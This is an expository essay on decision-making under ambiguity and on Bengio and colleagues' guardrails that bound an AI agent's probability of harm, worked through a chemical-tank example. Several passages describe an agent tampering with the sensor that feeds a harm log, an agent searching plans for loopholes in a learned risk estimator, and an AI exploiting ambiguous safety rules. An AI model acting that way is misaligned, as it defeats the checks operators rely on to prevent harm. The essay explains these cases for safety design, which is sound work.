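Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. When people choose between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black, they very often choose red. When the choice is between $100 for "red or yellow" and $100 for "black or yellow", the same people tend to choose "black or yellow".

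Expected utility cannot explain both choices, whatever probabilities r, b and y are assigned to red, black and yellow. Preferring red to black requires r > b, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" requires b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r.

The choices break the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two actions share in some event shouldn't affect the choice between them. Yellow pays nothing in either of the first two bets and $100 in both of the others, so changing its payoff shouldn't reverse anyone's preference. Ellsberg reported that many of the people he questioned, including Savage, kept to their choices after thinking them over.

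Ellsberg's evidence was informal. Later experiments found the pattern in many subjects, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, though some suggest it is less common than people once thought. Ordinary probabilities could also explain the pattern if people suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

Ellsberg's explanation was that people respond to ambiguity, meaning that their information about the odds is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. He suggested that they act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, without expecting it to happen. For the tank, giving three quarters of the weight to the average risk and one quarter to the risk under the worst theory gives a risk of about 0.30.

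### Choosing by the worst prior

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), developed a formal rule for this kind of caution. For each action f, the chooser calculates the expected utility under every prior P in a set C and keeps the lowest:

J(f) = min over P in C of the expected utility of f under P

The chooser then takes the action with the highest J. In Ellsberg's urn, assume that C allows black any probability from 0 to 2/3 and that utility is proportional to money. At worst, the bet on red is then worth $33, the bet on black nothing, the bet on "red or yellow" $33, and the bet on "black or yellow" $67. The rule therefore produces both common choices, which are red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

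Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences fit the rule exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms. One of these, certainty-independence, weakens a standard axiom of expected utility. It requires that someone who prefers f to g still prefer f after both are mixed in the same proportion with the same guaranteed outcome. The standard axiom requires this for mixtures with uncertain outcomes too.

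Another axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good actions be at least as good as either. The urn shows why a cautious person might accept it. A bet on black might have no chance of winning, and the same is true of a bet on yellow. But tossing a fair coin to choose between them wins with probability ½b + ½y, which is 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls.

For the tank, the rule's two extremes are the average and the worst case. If C contains only the first engineer's prior, the chooser acts on a risk of 0.103. If C also contains the second engineer's prior and those in between, the risk is 0.202, and if it contains every possible prior, the risk is 0.9. Depending on C, a maxmin chooser may therefore be only slightly more cautious than an ordinary Bayesian. However, the theorem infers C from preferences a person already has, so engineers can't use it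 to decide which C a guardrail should have.

### Two bets and a sure gain

Without a decision rule, a set of priors can leave the chooser stuck, because an action may look better than the alternative under some priors and worse under others. Critics call this paralysis. Defenders answer that being undecided is reasonable and differs from being indifferent. If one of two jobs added a dollar to its salary, someone indifferent between them would take that job, but someone undecided might remain so. Even if the defenders are right, a guardrail has to either allow the action or block it.

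Elga argues that no rule for imprecise probabilities is acceptable. Suppose someone's probability that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so Elga thinks refusing both is irrational.

Yet a maxmin chooser who considers the bets separately refuses both and forgoes a guaranteed $5. A has an expected loss of $5 if the chance of rain is 80%, and B has an expected loss of $7.50 if the chance is 10%.

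The chooser could instead evaluate every bet at the midpoint of the range, 45%, and would then never refuse both bets. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence about the stranger's bag is too thin to support an exact probability, it is odd for it to support a price of exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the next object is toothpaste.

A maxmin chooser who looks ahead does better. If she accepted A, she would also accept B, because the pair guarantees $5 and A alone might have an expected loss. If she refused A, she would refuse B too and end up with nothing. She therefore accepts A. Several philosophers pointed out that some imprecise rules forbid refusing both bets, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, acknowledged the correction. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, instead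 argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and they defend rules that merely permit a person to refuse both.

A guardrail that checks actions one at a time has the same limitation as the chooser in the example who doesn't look ahead. It could block two actions that are each risky alone but safe together, such as raising the inflow to a tank and opening its outlet. Checking whole plans would avoid this, but the calculation would be much harder.

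### Evidence that makes the range wider

With a set of priors, evidence can make people less certain. Suppose a valve is open with probability one half, and a lamp beside it indicates its position. Nobody knows whether the electrician wired the lamp to light when the valve is open or when it is closed. The set of priors therefore includes every probability from 0 to 1 that a lit lamp means an open valve.

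The lamp lights up. If the wiring is normal, the valve is open; otherwise it is shut. Each prior's probability for "open" now equals its probability for normal wiring, so the range has widened from exactly one half to everything between 0 and 1. The same would have happened if the lamp had stayed dark.

This widening is called dilation, and the lamp example is a variant of the philosopher Roger White's puzzle about a painted coin. White objects that people who know what their range will be after looking should have that range before they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia's reply is to imagine a group of people with precise opinions, such as engineers at the plant who agree about the valve but disagree about the wiring. After seeing the lamp, they would also disagree about the valve, though none of them would have reasoned badly.

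The reply explains the widening but doesn't remove its disadvantage. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, roughly speaking, someone with a single prior can expect to benefit from free information, but a maxmin chooser has no such assurance. For her, the worst-case expected value of a bet that pays $1 if the valve is open falls from 50 cents to zero once anyone looks at the lamp, so she might pay to keep it covered.

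A set of priors that is too wide can also prevent learning. If it includes every prior over the tank's three theories, the risk still ranges from 0.001 to 0.9 after a thousand measurements, because some priors give one theory a probability of 1, or so close to 1 that the measurements barely change it. Peter Walley, a statistician who did much to develop the field, regarded this as the natural result of claiming to know nothing, and noted that only slightly more informative priors allow learning.

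The tank example supports his claim. Suppose every prior in the set gives each theory a probability of at least 0.01. The upper probability of a rupture is then about 0.005 after the drop in pressure, a clear scan, and three independent readings in which the second gauge agrees with the first.

### How much caution is too much

A guardrail that relies on the most alarming theory can reject any action because of a single far-fetched theory. In simulations by Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail that counted very improbable theories as plausible rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely blew itself up but earned very little reward. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) lists among the open problems how to avoid underestimating the probability of harm without massively overestimating it.

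Excluding theories whose posterior is too low reduces the problem, but the worst-case risk then depends on the cutoff. The theory that the gauge is faulty has a posterior of 3.4%. The worst-case risk of raising the pressure is 0.9 if the guardrail includes this theory and 0.2 if it doesn't. A guardrail that uses the worst case therefore needs a principled reason for its cutoff.

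## Bounding the risk under a true theory nobody knows

In the oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues seek an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory, and they derive a cutoff for the worst-case guardrail from that target. If the tank's weld has a hairline crack, that probability is 0.2. A valid limit must then be at least 0.2, and the system has to produce it without knowing that the weld is cracked.

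The theorems assume realizability, meaning that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. The list of theories may be infinite, as long as they can be numbered one, two, three and so on. The theorems also assume that the system has the exact posterior. A co-author who introduced the work of Bengio and colleagues on two online forums expected readers to object that getting this posterior is the hard part, and agreed. The co-author described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

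### When the observations are independent

The simplest theorem covers independent and identically distributed data, where every observation comes from the same distribution regardless of the earlier ones, as with repeated throws of the same die.

For each theory, the system multiplies the posterior by the probability of harm. It picks the theory with the largest product and reports that theory's probability of harm, without weighting it by the posterior. For the tank, the products are 0.0006 for the sound weld, 0.0725 for the crack and 0.0302 for the faulty gauge, so the system picks the crack and reports 0.2. The three products add up to the averaged risk of 0.103, so the theory it picks is the one that contributes most to that average.

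According to the theorem, after some finite amount of data, the reported risk never falls below the true risk.

The proof first shows that the true theory's posterior eventually becomes the highest and stays there. This follows from a result Joseph Doob published in 1949. If the truth is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges on it with probability one. Convergence may fail when certain theories are true, but the total prior of those theories is zero. In a countable list of theories, it therefore can't fail when the true theory has a prior above zero.

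The rest is algebra. Write p_τ for the probability of harm under theory τ, τ* for the true theory and τ̃ for the one the rule picks. Once the true theory has the highest posterior,

P(τ* | D) × p_τ̃ ≥ P(τ̃ | D) × p_τ̃ ≥ P(τ* | D) × p_τ*

The left-hand inequality holds because no theory is more probable than the true one, and the right-hand inequality holds because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives p_τ̃ ≥ p_τ*. Since τ̃ is no more probable than the true theory, its product can be the largest only if it assigns harm at least as high a probability as the true theory does.

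The argument also works for any bounded quantity that can't be negative, such as the expected number of injuries. It covers every action at once, because the amount of data it requires depends only on the posteriors.

Nobody can tell when there is enough data. Suppose the gauge is faulty, so the true risk is 0.9, but the rule reports 0.2. After one drop, the crack is 10.8 times as probable as the faulty gauge, and the rule will keep picking the crack until that ratio falls below 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. With a faulty gauge, drops occur on half the nights. Each drop multiplies the ratio by 1.2 and each quiet night multiplies it by 0.8, so it typically falls by about 2% a night. The rule would therefore report too low a risk for about 43 nights, and a later run of drops could bring the error back. If the weld is cracked instead, the report of 0.2 is already correct. The engineers can't tell which case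 they are in, because that depends on which theory is true.

The theories also have to predict different data. If the crack and the faulty gauge implied exactly the same readings, the odds between them would stay at their prior value of nine to one. The rule would then report 0.2 forever, even if the gauge were faulty. The theorem rules this out by requiring the theories to be distinct as distributions over the data. But a guardrail would also have to handle theories that differ only in what they predict for an action nobody has tried.

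For very safe actions, the rule can instead overstate the risk. Suppose that much more data has raised the posterior of the sound-weld theory to 0.99999, and that under this theory lowering the pressure has a one-in-a-million risk of harm. A strange theory has the remaining posterior of 0.00001 and predicts harm with probability 0.9. The product of posterior and harm probability is nine times as large for the strange theory, so the rule gives a risk of 0.9, although the averaged risk is about one in 100,000. More independent data would eventually correct this, because the strange theory's posterior would keep falling.

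The assumption of independence is hard to defend for a plant with an AI agent in it, because steel ages, seasons change, and the agent's own actions affect what the sensors record next. Bengio and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic, and for safety-critical decisions they prefer to assume less and accept a looser bound.

### How far the true theory can fall

When observations are not independent, a theory gives probabilities to whole sequences of them, and each observation may depend on everything before it. The true theory's posterior may never approach one, because a wrong theory that makes the same predictions from some point on will keep its share of the weight permanently. But the true theory's posterior is unlikely to fall very far, and this is enough to prove a bound on the risk.

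The proof follows one divided by the true theory's posterior, which rises when the evidence misleads. Call it W. Suppose the weld is cracked, so W starts at 1 ÷ 0.09 = 11.11. With a crack, the chance of a drop tonight is 0.6. A drop would raise the crack's posterior to 0.362 and bring W down to 2.76. A quiet night, with a chance of 0.4, would lower the posterior to 0.042 and take W up to 23.64. The expected value of W after tonight is

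0.6 × 2.76 + 0.4 × 23.64 = 11.11

which is exactly where it started.

This is no accident of the numbers. Let τ*(z) be the probability that the true theory gives to the next observation z, and m(z) the averaged prediction of all the theories. By Bayes' rule, observing z multiplies the true theory's posterior by τ*(z) ÷ m(z), and so multiplies W by m(z) ÷ τ*(z). Since the true theory also governs how often each z occurs, the expected new value of W is

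Σ τ*(z) × W × m(z) ÷ τ*(z) = W × Σ m(z) ≤ W

The true theory's probabilities cancel. The remaining sum is at most one because it adds the averaged prediction's probabilities only for observations that are possible under the true theory. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises in expectation a supermartingale.

An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits how high such a quantity can climb. Under Markov's inequality, a simpler result, a quantity that can't be negative and has an average of one has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being 20 or more. Ville's inequality extends this from a single time to all future times, according to *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), so the chance that the quantity *ever* reaches 20 times its starting value is still at most 1 in 20.

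Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose expected price never rises. Suppose an investor buys it and sells if the price ever reaches 20 times what she paid. The chance of that is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise her expected proceeds would exceed the purchase price, which is impossible if the expected price never rises.

W reaches 1/δ times its starting value exactly when the true theory's posterior falls to δ times its prior. So for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

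P(τ* | D) ≥ δ × P(τ*) at every moment from now on

If the weld is cracked and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the crack's posterior never drops below 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045. The remaining chance of at most 5% covers all future nights combined. A method with an independent 5% chance of failing each night would have a more than 99% chance of failing at least once in 100 nights.

The 95% refers to possible histories of a cracked tank. If the engineers could replay many such histories, the crack's posterior would stay above 0.0045 the whole time in at least 95% of them. The 95% is not the probability, given last night's reading, that the true theory has a posterior above some number.

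The limit can't be improved much in general. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and gives the first reading a probability of 0.05. Its only rival gives that reading a probability of 1, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If the reading occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to 0.000505 and stays there, just above the limit of 0.0005. Bengio and colleagues prove the general version of this example. Ville's inequality is also "quite tight" for most practical processes, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a review of the field.

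### From the posterior to the risk

The limit on the posterior leads directly to a bound on harm. Whenever the true theory's posterior is at least δ times its prior,

p_τ* ≤ P(τ* | D) × p_τ* ÷ (δ × P(τ*)) ≤ max over τ of P(τ | D) × p_τ ÷ (δ × P(τ*))

Because nobody knows the true theory, the last step replaces it with the theory that has the largest product. The result is the same largest-product rule as before, with a correction for how improbable the true theory may have become.

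For the tank, if the weld is cracked, the bound is 0.0725 ÷ 0.0045, or about 16. No probability exceeds 1, so this bound gives no information. The bound is useful only for actions that are very safe under every plausible theory. Suppose the risk of lowering the pressure is 0.00001 with a sound weld, 0.0001 with a crack and 0.001 with a faulty gauge. The largest product is then 0.000036, and the bound is 0.000036 ÷ 0.0045, or 0.008.

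Bengio and colleagues get a stronger bound by taking the worst case over a limited set of theories. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each theory τ that satisfies

P(τ | D) ≥ α × (the summed posterior of τ and all likelier theories)

for some chosen fraction α. These theories form the plausible set. The reported risk is the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts.

After one drop, the sound weld ranks first and always qualifies. The crack has a probability of 0.362, which is 37.5% of the 0.966 that it and the sound weld have together. The faulty gauge has 3.4% of the total probability.

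| α | Plausible set | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Sound weld | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | Sound weld, crack | 0.2 |
| 0.03 | Sound weld, crack, faulty gauge | 0.9 |

The theorem requires α to be less than δ times the true theory's prior, P(τ*). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the plausible set, and the reported risk is never below the true risk. This is because, with that probability, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ × P(τ*), which is more than α, and the summed posterior on the right-hand side of the condition can't exceed one.

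If the weld is cracked and δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.0045. The plausible set then includes the faulty gauge, and the bound is 0.9. The true risk is 0.2, so the bound is valid but loose. Setting α at 0.1 would give a bound of exactly 0.2, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it, because 0.1 is higher than the crack's prior. To exclude the faulty gauge on the present evidence, α has to be above 0.034, so δ has to be above 0.37, and the confidence in the bound drops below 63%.

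The set is never empty because each theory is compared with the likelier ones, not with a fixed cutoff. If a million theories each had a posterior of one in a million, a fixed cutoff of 0.03 would exclude them all. The set is also always finite, because each theory after the first must multiply the summed posterior by at least 1/(1 − α), and the sum can't exceed one. With α at 0.03 and a leading theory at 0.604, no more than 17 theories could qualify, however many were considered.

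The bound holds for every action at once. The guarantee is therefore no weaker when an agent searches through thousands of plans for one that the guardrail assesses incorrectly, provided that the system computes the plausible set exactly.

### Where the plausible set came from

Bengio and colleagues adapted the plausible set from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which used it for a machine that learns to imitate a person. There, the theories are models of how the person chooses actions. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives that action. Where the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose. Using the lowest probability makes the imitator cautious, just as using the highest probability of harm makes a guardrail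 cautious.

In a small test, the imitator learned to relay restaurant preferences for three fussy clients of a travel agency. A client would quit once the recommendations clearly stopped matching his tastes. The imitator used about half a million models of the person who normally did the job, and Cohen and colleagues set α at 10^(−14). They did 20 runs of 32,768 steps, with a client request on roughly three eighths of the steps. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. If the models had equal priors, the chance of ever losing the true one would have been at most about five in a billion. So a tiny α doesn't have to make a system useless, at least when each request provides evidence about the next and all the models have the same simple form.

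### Theories that the records can't separate

The plausible set keeps theories separate even when the data can't distinguish them, and Bengio and colleagues use this to deal with faulty records of harm. Suppose that under one theory, harm occurs when the tank ruptures, and under another, it occurs when the plant's log records a rupture. While the log works, both theories predict the same entries, so the odds between them stay at their prior value no matter how much data is collected.

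If α is small enough, however, the plausible set very likely contains both theories. Suppose the agent proposes to disconnect the sensor that feeds the log. The theory about log entries may predict no harm, but if the theory about real ruptures also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the worst-case risk is high and the guardrail blocks the action.

This works only for the first act of tampering. Once the log is wrong, its entries count as evidence against the theory about real ruptures, so that theory's posterior may fall steeply.

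### Choosing α without knowing the true theory's prior

To apply the theorem, someone has to set α below δ times the prior of a theory that nobody can identify. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below that prior, but say they can't give general guidance on estimating it.

When the list of theories is short, the engineers can choose α so that the guarantee holds whichever theory is true. The faulty-gauge theory has the smallest of the three priors, 0.01, so with δ at 0.05, any α below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 is small enough. The smaller α makes the bound harder to tighten. The agreeing readings in the table come from a second gauge like the one in the engineers' example.

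| Evidence | Posterior of the faulty gauge | Bound with α = 0.004 | Bound with α = 0.0004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drop | 0.034 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One drop, one agreeing reading | 0.0007 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| One drop, two agreeing readings | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With α at 0.004, the bound holds with at least 95% confidence if the weld is sound or cracked, and one agreeing reading is enough to bring the bound down to 0.2. With α at 0.0004, it holds with the same confidence if the gauge is faulty as well, but bringing it down then takes a second, independent reading. The bound would be valid without either reading, but too high to be useful.

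Someone who trusts the prior can also calculate an overall chance of failure. If the true theory has prior P(τ), the chance that the set ever loses it is at most α ÷ P(τ), and never more than one. Averaging this over the prior gives at most

Σ min(P(τ), α)

For the tank, an α of 0.03 gives 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07, so someone who believes the plant's records can be at least 93% confident that the set will always contain the true theory. But if the gauge is faulty, the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because 0.03 is higher than the prior probability of a faulty gauge.

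Another option, from *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020), is to keep every theory whose posterior is more than δ times its prior. By the same argument from Ville's inequality, this set contains the truth at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, and nobody has to estimate the truth's prior. The guarantee holds even if the prior is bad, though the set is then wider. The paper illustrates the method with an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls, drawn one at a time without replacement. After 61 draws, an observer could conclude with 95% confidence that most of the balls were green, and could have checked after every draw without invalidating the result.

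Related methods compare likelihoods directly. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) traces them to work by the statistician Herbert Robbins in 1970.

For the tank, the rule of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas gives the same answers as an α of 0.0004. After one agreeing reading, the faulty-gauge theory still has 7% of its prior probability, so the rule keeps it, and a second agreeing reading removes it. For a general system, their rule would be much too cautious. It keeps even a theory with a prior of 10^(−50) if the theory fits the data as well as the average, and one of those theories may well predict disaster for any action. An urn avoids this problem because it has a limited number of possible contents, each of which gives a definite prediction about the next draw. A guardrail that starts from every describable theory has to ignore some of them, and α determines which.

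### The cost of a hundred-bit truth

The required α becomes extremely small when the prior depends on description length. A true theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about 2^(−100), or 8 × 10^(−31). With δ at 0.05, α must be below about 4 × 10^(−32).

Such an α admits a vast number of theories. Suppose the most likely theory has a posterior of one half. Any theory that fits the data equally well then qualifies even if its description is 103 bits longer. In a compact language, that may be enough to add an exception, such as "but the tank bursts if anyone raises the pressure above the record". Ordinary data would never rule out the longer theory. Similar exceptions could make almost any new action look deadly. The bound would still be valid, but a guardrail that used it would reject nearly everything new. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some simple theories may predict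 harm from harmless actions even after an arbitrarily large amount of data.

Raising the confidence level lowers the permitted α comparatively little. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 divides α by 100, the same effect as making the true theory about seven bits longer. Choosing a description language in which the true theory is 30 bits shorter would raise α by a factor of about a billion.

Keeping the true theory in a set also tends to involve far more errors or requests for help than predicting well on average. For a 100-bit true theory, Solomonoff's guarantee limits the extra log loss from averaging over theories to 100 bits. Cohen and colleagues point out that errors in ordinary Bayesian prediction tend to grow with the logarithm of one over the true theory's prior, while errors in methods that pick out the most probable theories tend to grow with one over the prior. Their limit on how much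 the imitator asks for help grows even faster. Once α is suitably small, it grows with the fourth power of one over the prior, so halving the prior multiplies the limit by 16. They say they don't know whether a better rate is possible.

A partial remedy, supported by an informal argument, is to collect data before switching on the guardrail and treat the resulting posterior as the new prior. If the data raised the posterior of the 100-bit true theory to 0.01, α would only need to be below 0.0005 from then on. This works best when each observation contradicts a large share of the rival theories. In the worst case, a great many rivals each disagree with the true theory at only one moment, and the data remove them one at a time. The data also cannot distinguish between theories that differ only about untried actions.

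*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is cautious without using a plausible set, taking one average over all the theories instead. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as some large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain and much to lose from an unfamiliar plan. When the value it expects falls below a fixed level, it hands control to a trusted mentor. The limit on how far the agent falls short of its best mentor depends on the natural logarithm of one over the true theory's prior, which is about 69 for a 100-bit theory with a prior of 2^-100.

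They also prove that if an event is new and simple to describe, the agent's own optimising can't cause it before a mentor has. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, this is a tighter safety result than the one for a 2020 agent that took the worst case over world models. But it differs from the guarantee Bengio and colleagues want, because it depends on mentors who already behave safely and doesn't give a risk for a particular action that a guardrail could compare with a threshold.

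### Searching for the cautious theory

Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. An approximate posterior can be nearly right everywhere and still leave out the one theory that determines the bound.

Random draws from the posterior are unlikely to find that theory. With an α of 4 × 10^(−32), a theory at the edge of the set would take about 8 × 10^31 draws to have a 95% chance of appearing once. Checking whether a known theory belongs in the set is also difficult, because the test uses the summed posterior of every likelier theory. If the system has missed some of those, the sum is too small and the set will include theories that don't qualify, which makes the guardrail too cautious. If the system has missed the theory in the set that gives the highest probability of harm, the reported risk is too low and the proof no longer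 applies.

The set of plausible theories doesn't depend on the action and changes only when new data arrive, so a system could store a small set and check each proposed action against it. With a set of 10^31 theories, the system would have to run a separate search for each action, because the theory that assigns the highest risk to raising the pressure may assign little risk to opening a valve.

Bengio suggests searching for the cautious theory with a neural network that samples at a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the network samples theories in proportion to posterior times harm. For the tank, it would pick the faulty gauge about 29% of the time, compared with 3.4% for draws from the posterior. Lowering the temperature raises each product to a higher power before sampling, which concentrates the draws on the theory with the largest product. Here that theory is the crack, which accounts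 for 70% of the draws at a temperature of 1, 85% at a half and 97% at a quarter. An annealed search starts at a high temperature, so that the sampler explores widely, and gradually lowers it.

For the tank, this finds the crack, which is the right answer for the largest-product rule but not for the plausible set with α at 0.004, where the bound comes from the faulty gauge. A search for that bound has to give more weight to harm and much less to the posterior, while still rejecting theories below the cutoff. Even a very good search gives only the highest risk found so far. Sampling can't show that this is an upper limit, because it can't rule out a plausible theory that gives a higher risk.

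A complete theory of a chemical plant may also be too large to search for. Bengio suggests looking for partial explanations instead, like the cautious stories people tell themselves before a dangerous decision: the weld has a crack, the extra pressure widens it, and the tank bursts. Each story covers many complete theories, and its probability is the sum of theirs, so it could be much easier to find than any one of them. But the existing theorems are about complete theories, and he lists a bound for partial ones as an open problem.

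Errors in a learned estimator could also let an agent exploit it, a possibility that the exact theorem excludes. If the network misses cautious theories for certain kinds of action, an agent that tries many plans may come to favour those actions. Bengio asks how anyone could be sure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

In their 2026 paper on honesty, Bengio and colleagues measure harm under the posterior instead of under the unknown true theory. A guardrail based on this measure needs only the probability of harm averaged over theories, so it doesn't have to search a set of plausible theories or choose α. But even when computed exactly, that average can be far below the true risk.

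## From a risk figure to a decision on an action

A risk figure protects the tank only if some procedure uses it to stop the agent. In the oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail that removes an action from the agent's options if the action's estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C.

### One proposal, step by step

Suppose the agent proposes to raise the pressure from 6 to 7 bar. The program around the system records the context (the action, the current readings and the time). It then requests the probability that the tank ruptures within a day.

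The question has to treat the action as something the agent does, not something an observer notices. Suppose the plant's operators used to test the weld before raising the pressure. They went ahead 90% of the time if the weld was sound and 10% of the time if it was cracked. Their test couldn't detect a faulty gauge, so they also went ahead 90% of the time when the gauge was faulty. A system that learns only that the pressure is going up will infer that the weld has probably passed a test, and its averaged risk will fall from 0.103 to 0.057. But the agent hasn't tested the weld, so the averaged risk should stay at 0.103. In their 2026 paper on honesty, Bengio and colleagues phrase the guardrail's questions as interventions, meaning questions about what would follow if somebody imposed the action, regardless of what usually leads to it.

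The decision then depends on the threshold and on which risk figure the guardrail uses.

| Risk figure after one drop | Value | Decision if C = 0.15 | Decision if C = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the theories | 0.103 | Allow | Allow |
| Largest-product rule | 0.2 | Refuse | Allow |
| Plausible set with α = 0.03 | 0.9 | Refuse | Refuse |

If the guardrail refuses an action, the agent can propose another, which the guardrail also checks. If every proposal is refused, the plant needs a fallback, such as holding the pressure steady, calling an operator or ordering an ultrasound scan.

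The check happens at the moment of action because nobody can test an AI system in every possible situation beforehand. Bengio and colleagues expect that judging one specific action will usually be much easier.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The guardrail is part of a wider research programme. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which is produced by three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides the guarantee that the system meets the specification, to the extent that the world model is right. For the tank, the world model is the weighted set of theories, the specification is that the probability of a rupture must not exceed a tolerated level, and the verifier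 is the calculation that compares the risk with C.

The case for this approach is that tests can find faults but can't show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of release. They compare AI with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

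They accept guarantees of several strengths. The strongest is a formal proof, a weaker one is an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and the weakest is an estimate that approaches such a limit as computing power grows. The bounds in the oracle paper are of the middle kind if someone can compute them exactly. A neural network that approximates them offers the weakest kind at best.

Dalrymple and colleagues also grade world models by level. Level 0 is having no world model, and Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. They place Bengio's approach at Level 2, a learned distribution over causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the models, and at Level 4, the models are provably sound simplifications of physical law.

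A guarantee can fail if the world model is wrong. In one example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a plan proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and the plan has 100 steps, this lower bound is about 0.90.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The first is that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. The second reply is weaker, because an agent only has to predict the one path it means to take, while a verifier has to cover every path that leads to harm.

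In narrow settings, engineers already write specifications and verify controllers against them, for example to keep robots from colliding. For general systems, the oracle paper calls it an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the programme. The July 2026 paper formally defines a guardrail for the Scientist AI. However, even for an exact posterior, it only assumes that the guardrail would keep the total risk within its limit, and it says that designers must check this assumption for each kind of harm and each deployment.

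### What counts as harm

Bengio and colleagues let people decide which event the guardrail should prevent, because this is a decision about values, and people can state it in ordinary language. They admit that a definition of harm that could withstand an optimiser searching for gaps would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think the definition can be imperfect in their design because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis.

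The difficulty is similar to that of writing laws. In their 2025 plan for the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues note that people work hard to find ways to satisfy the letter of a law but not its spirit. A capable AI could exploit a small ambiguity in its safety instructions in the same way.

Averaging over the readings of an ambiguous rule partly solves the problem. Suppose the system gives 0.2 weight to the reading of "releases" that includes gas venting through the relief valve. Each theory of the tank then splits into two, one for each reading. Suppose also that raising the pressure opens the valve half the time, whatever the state of the tank.

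The averaged risk rises from 0.103 to 0.193. With α at 0.1, the plausible set used to contain the sound weld and the crack, with a worst-case risk of 0.2. It now also contains "sound weld, and venting counts", which has a posterior of 0.121 and a risk of about 0.5. If C is 0.15, a guardrail that uses the average would have allowed the action under the narrow reading but now refuses it.

More gauge readings can't show which interpretation of the rule is correct, because both interpretations predict the same data about the tank. But an engineer can ask whoever wrote the rule what it means. A guardrail that reports the source of its uncertainty can therefore help the plant avoid a scan that wouldn't resolve it.

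The remedy assumes that one reading is correct. But Dalrymple and colleagues observe that "harm" is also vague, and that people disagree in borderline cases about whether anyone was harmed. In these cases the weights can at most predict how a particular group of people would judge, and somebody has to choose that group.

The system also needs data that connect events in the world to harm. The oracle paper leaves collecting these data to future work and says that labelling enough examples by hand is impractical.

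### Compared with doing nothing

So far, leaving the pressure alone has carried no risk. Suppose instead that low pressure lets air leak in, which can form an explosive mixture, and that harm now also includes losing the tank to an explosion. If doing nothing carries a risk of 0.05, a guardrail with C at 0.04 blocks raising the pressure, but it also blocks flushing the tank with nitrogen, which is safer than doing nothing at a risk of 0.045.

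In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much an output adds to the risk. Their guardrail decides whether to release an answer, and the alternative is to withhold it. They use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. For the tank, the change is

ln(0.103 ÷ 0.897) − ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95) = −2.16 + 2.94 = 0.78

which means that raising the pressure multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.2. The guardrail refuses if the change reaches a set limit, here called M. It counts any decrease as zero, so the nitrogen would pass. With M at 0.5 it would refuse to raise the pressure, and with M at 1 it would allow it.

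The change in the average can hide a disagreement about whether acting is dangerous at all. In this table, the risks of doing nothing average 0.05.

| Theory | Risk of doing nothing | Risk of raising the pressure | Change in log-odds |
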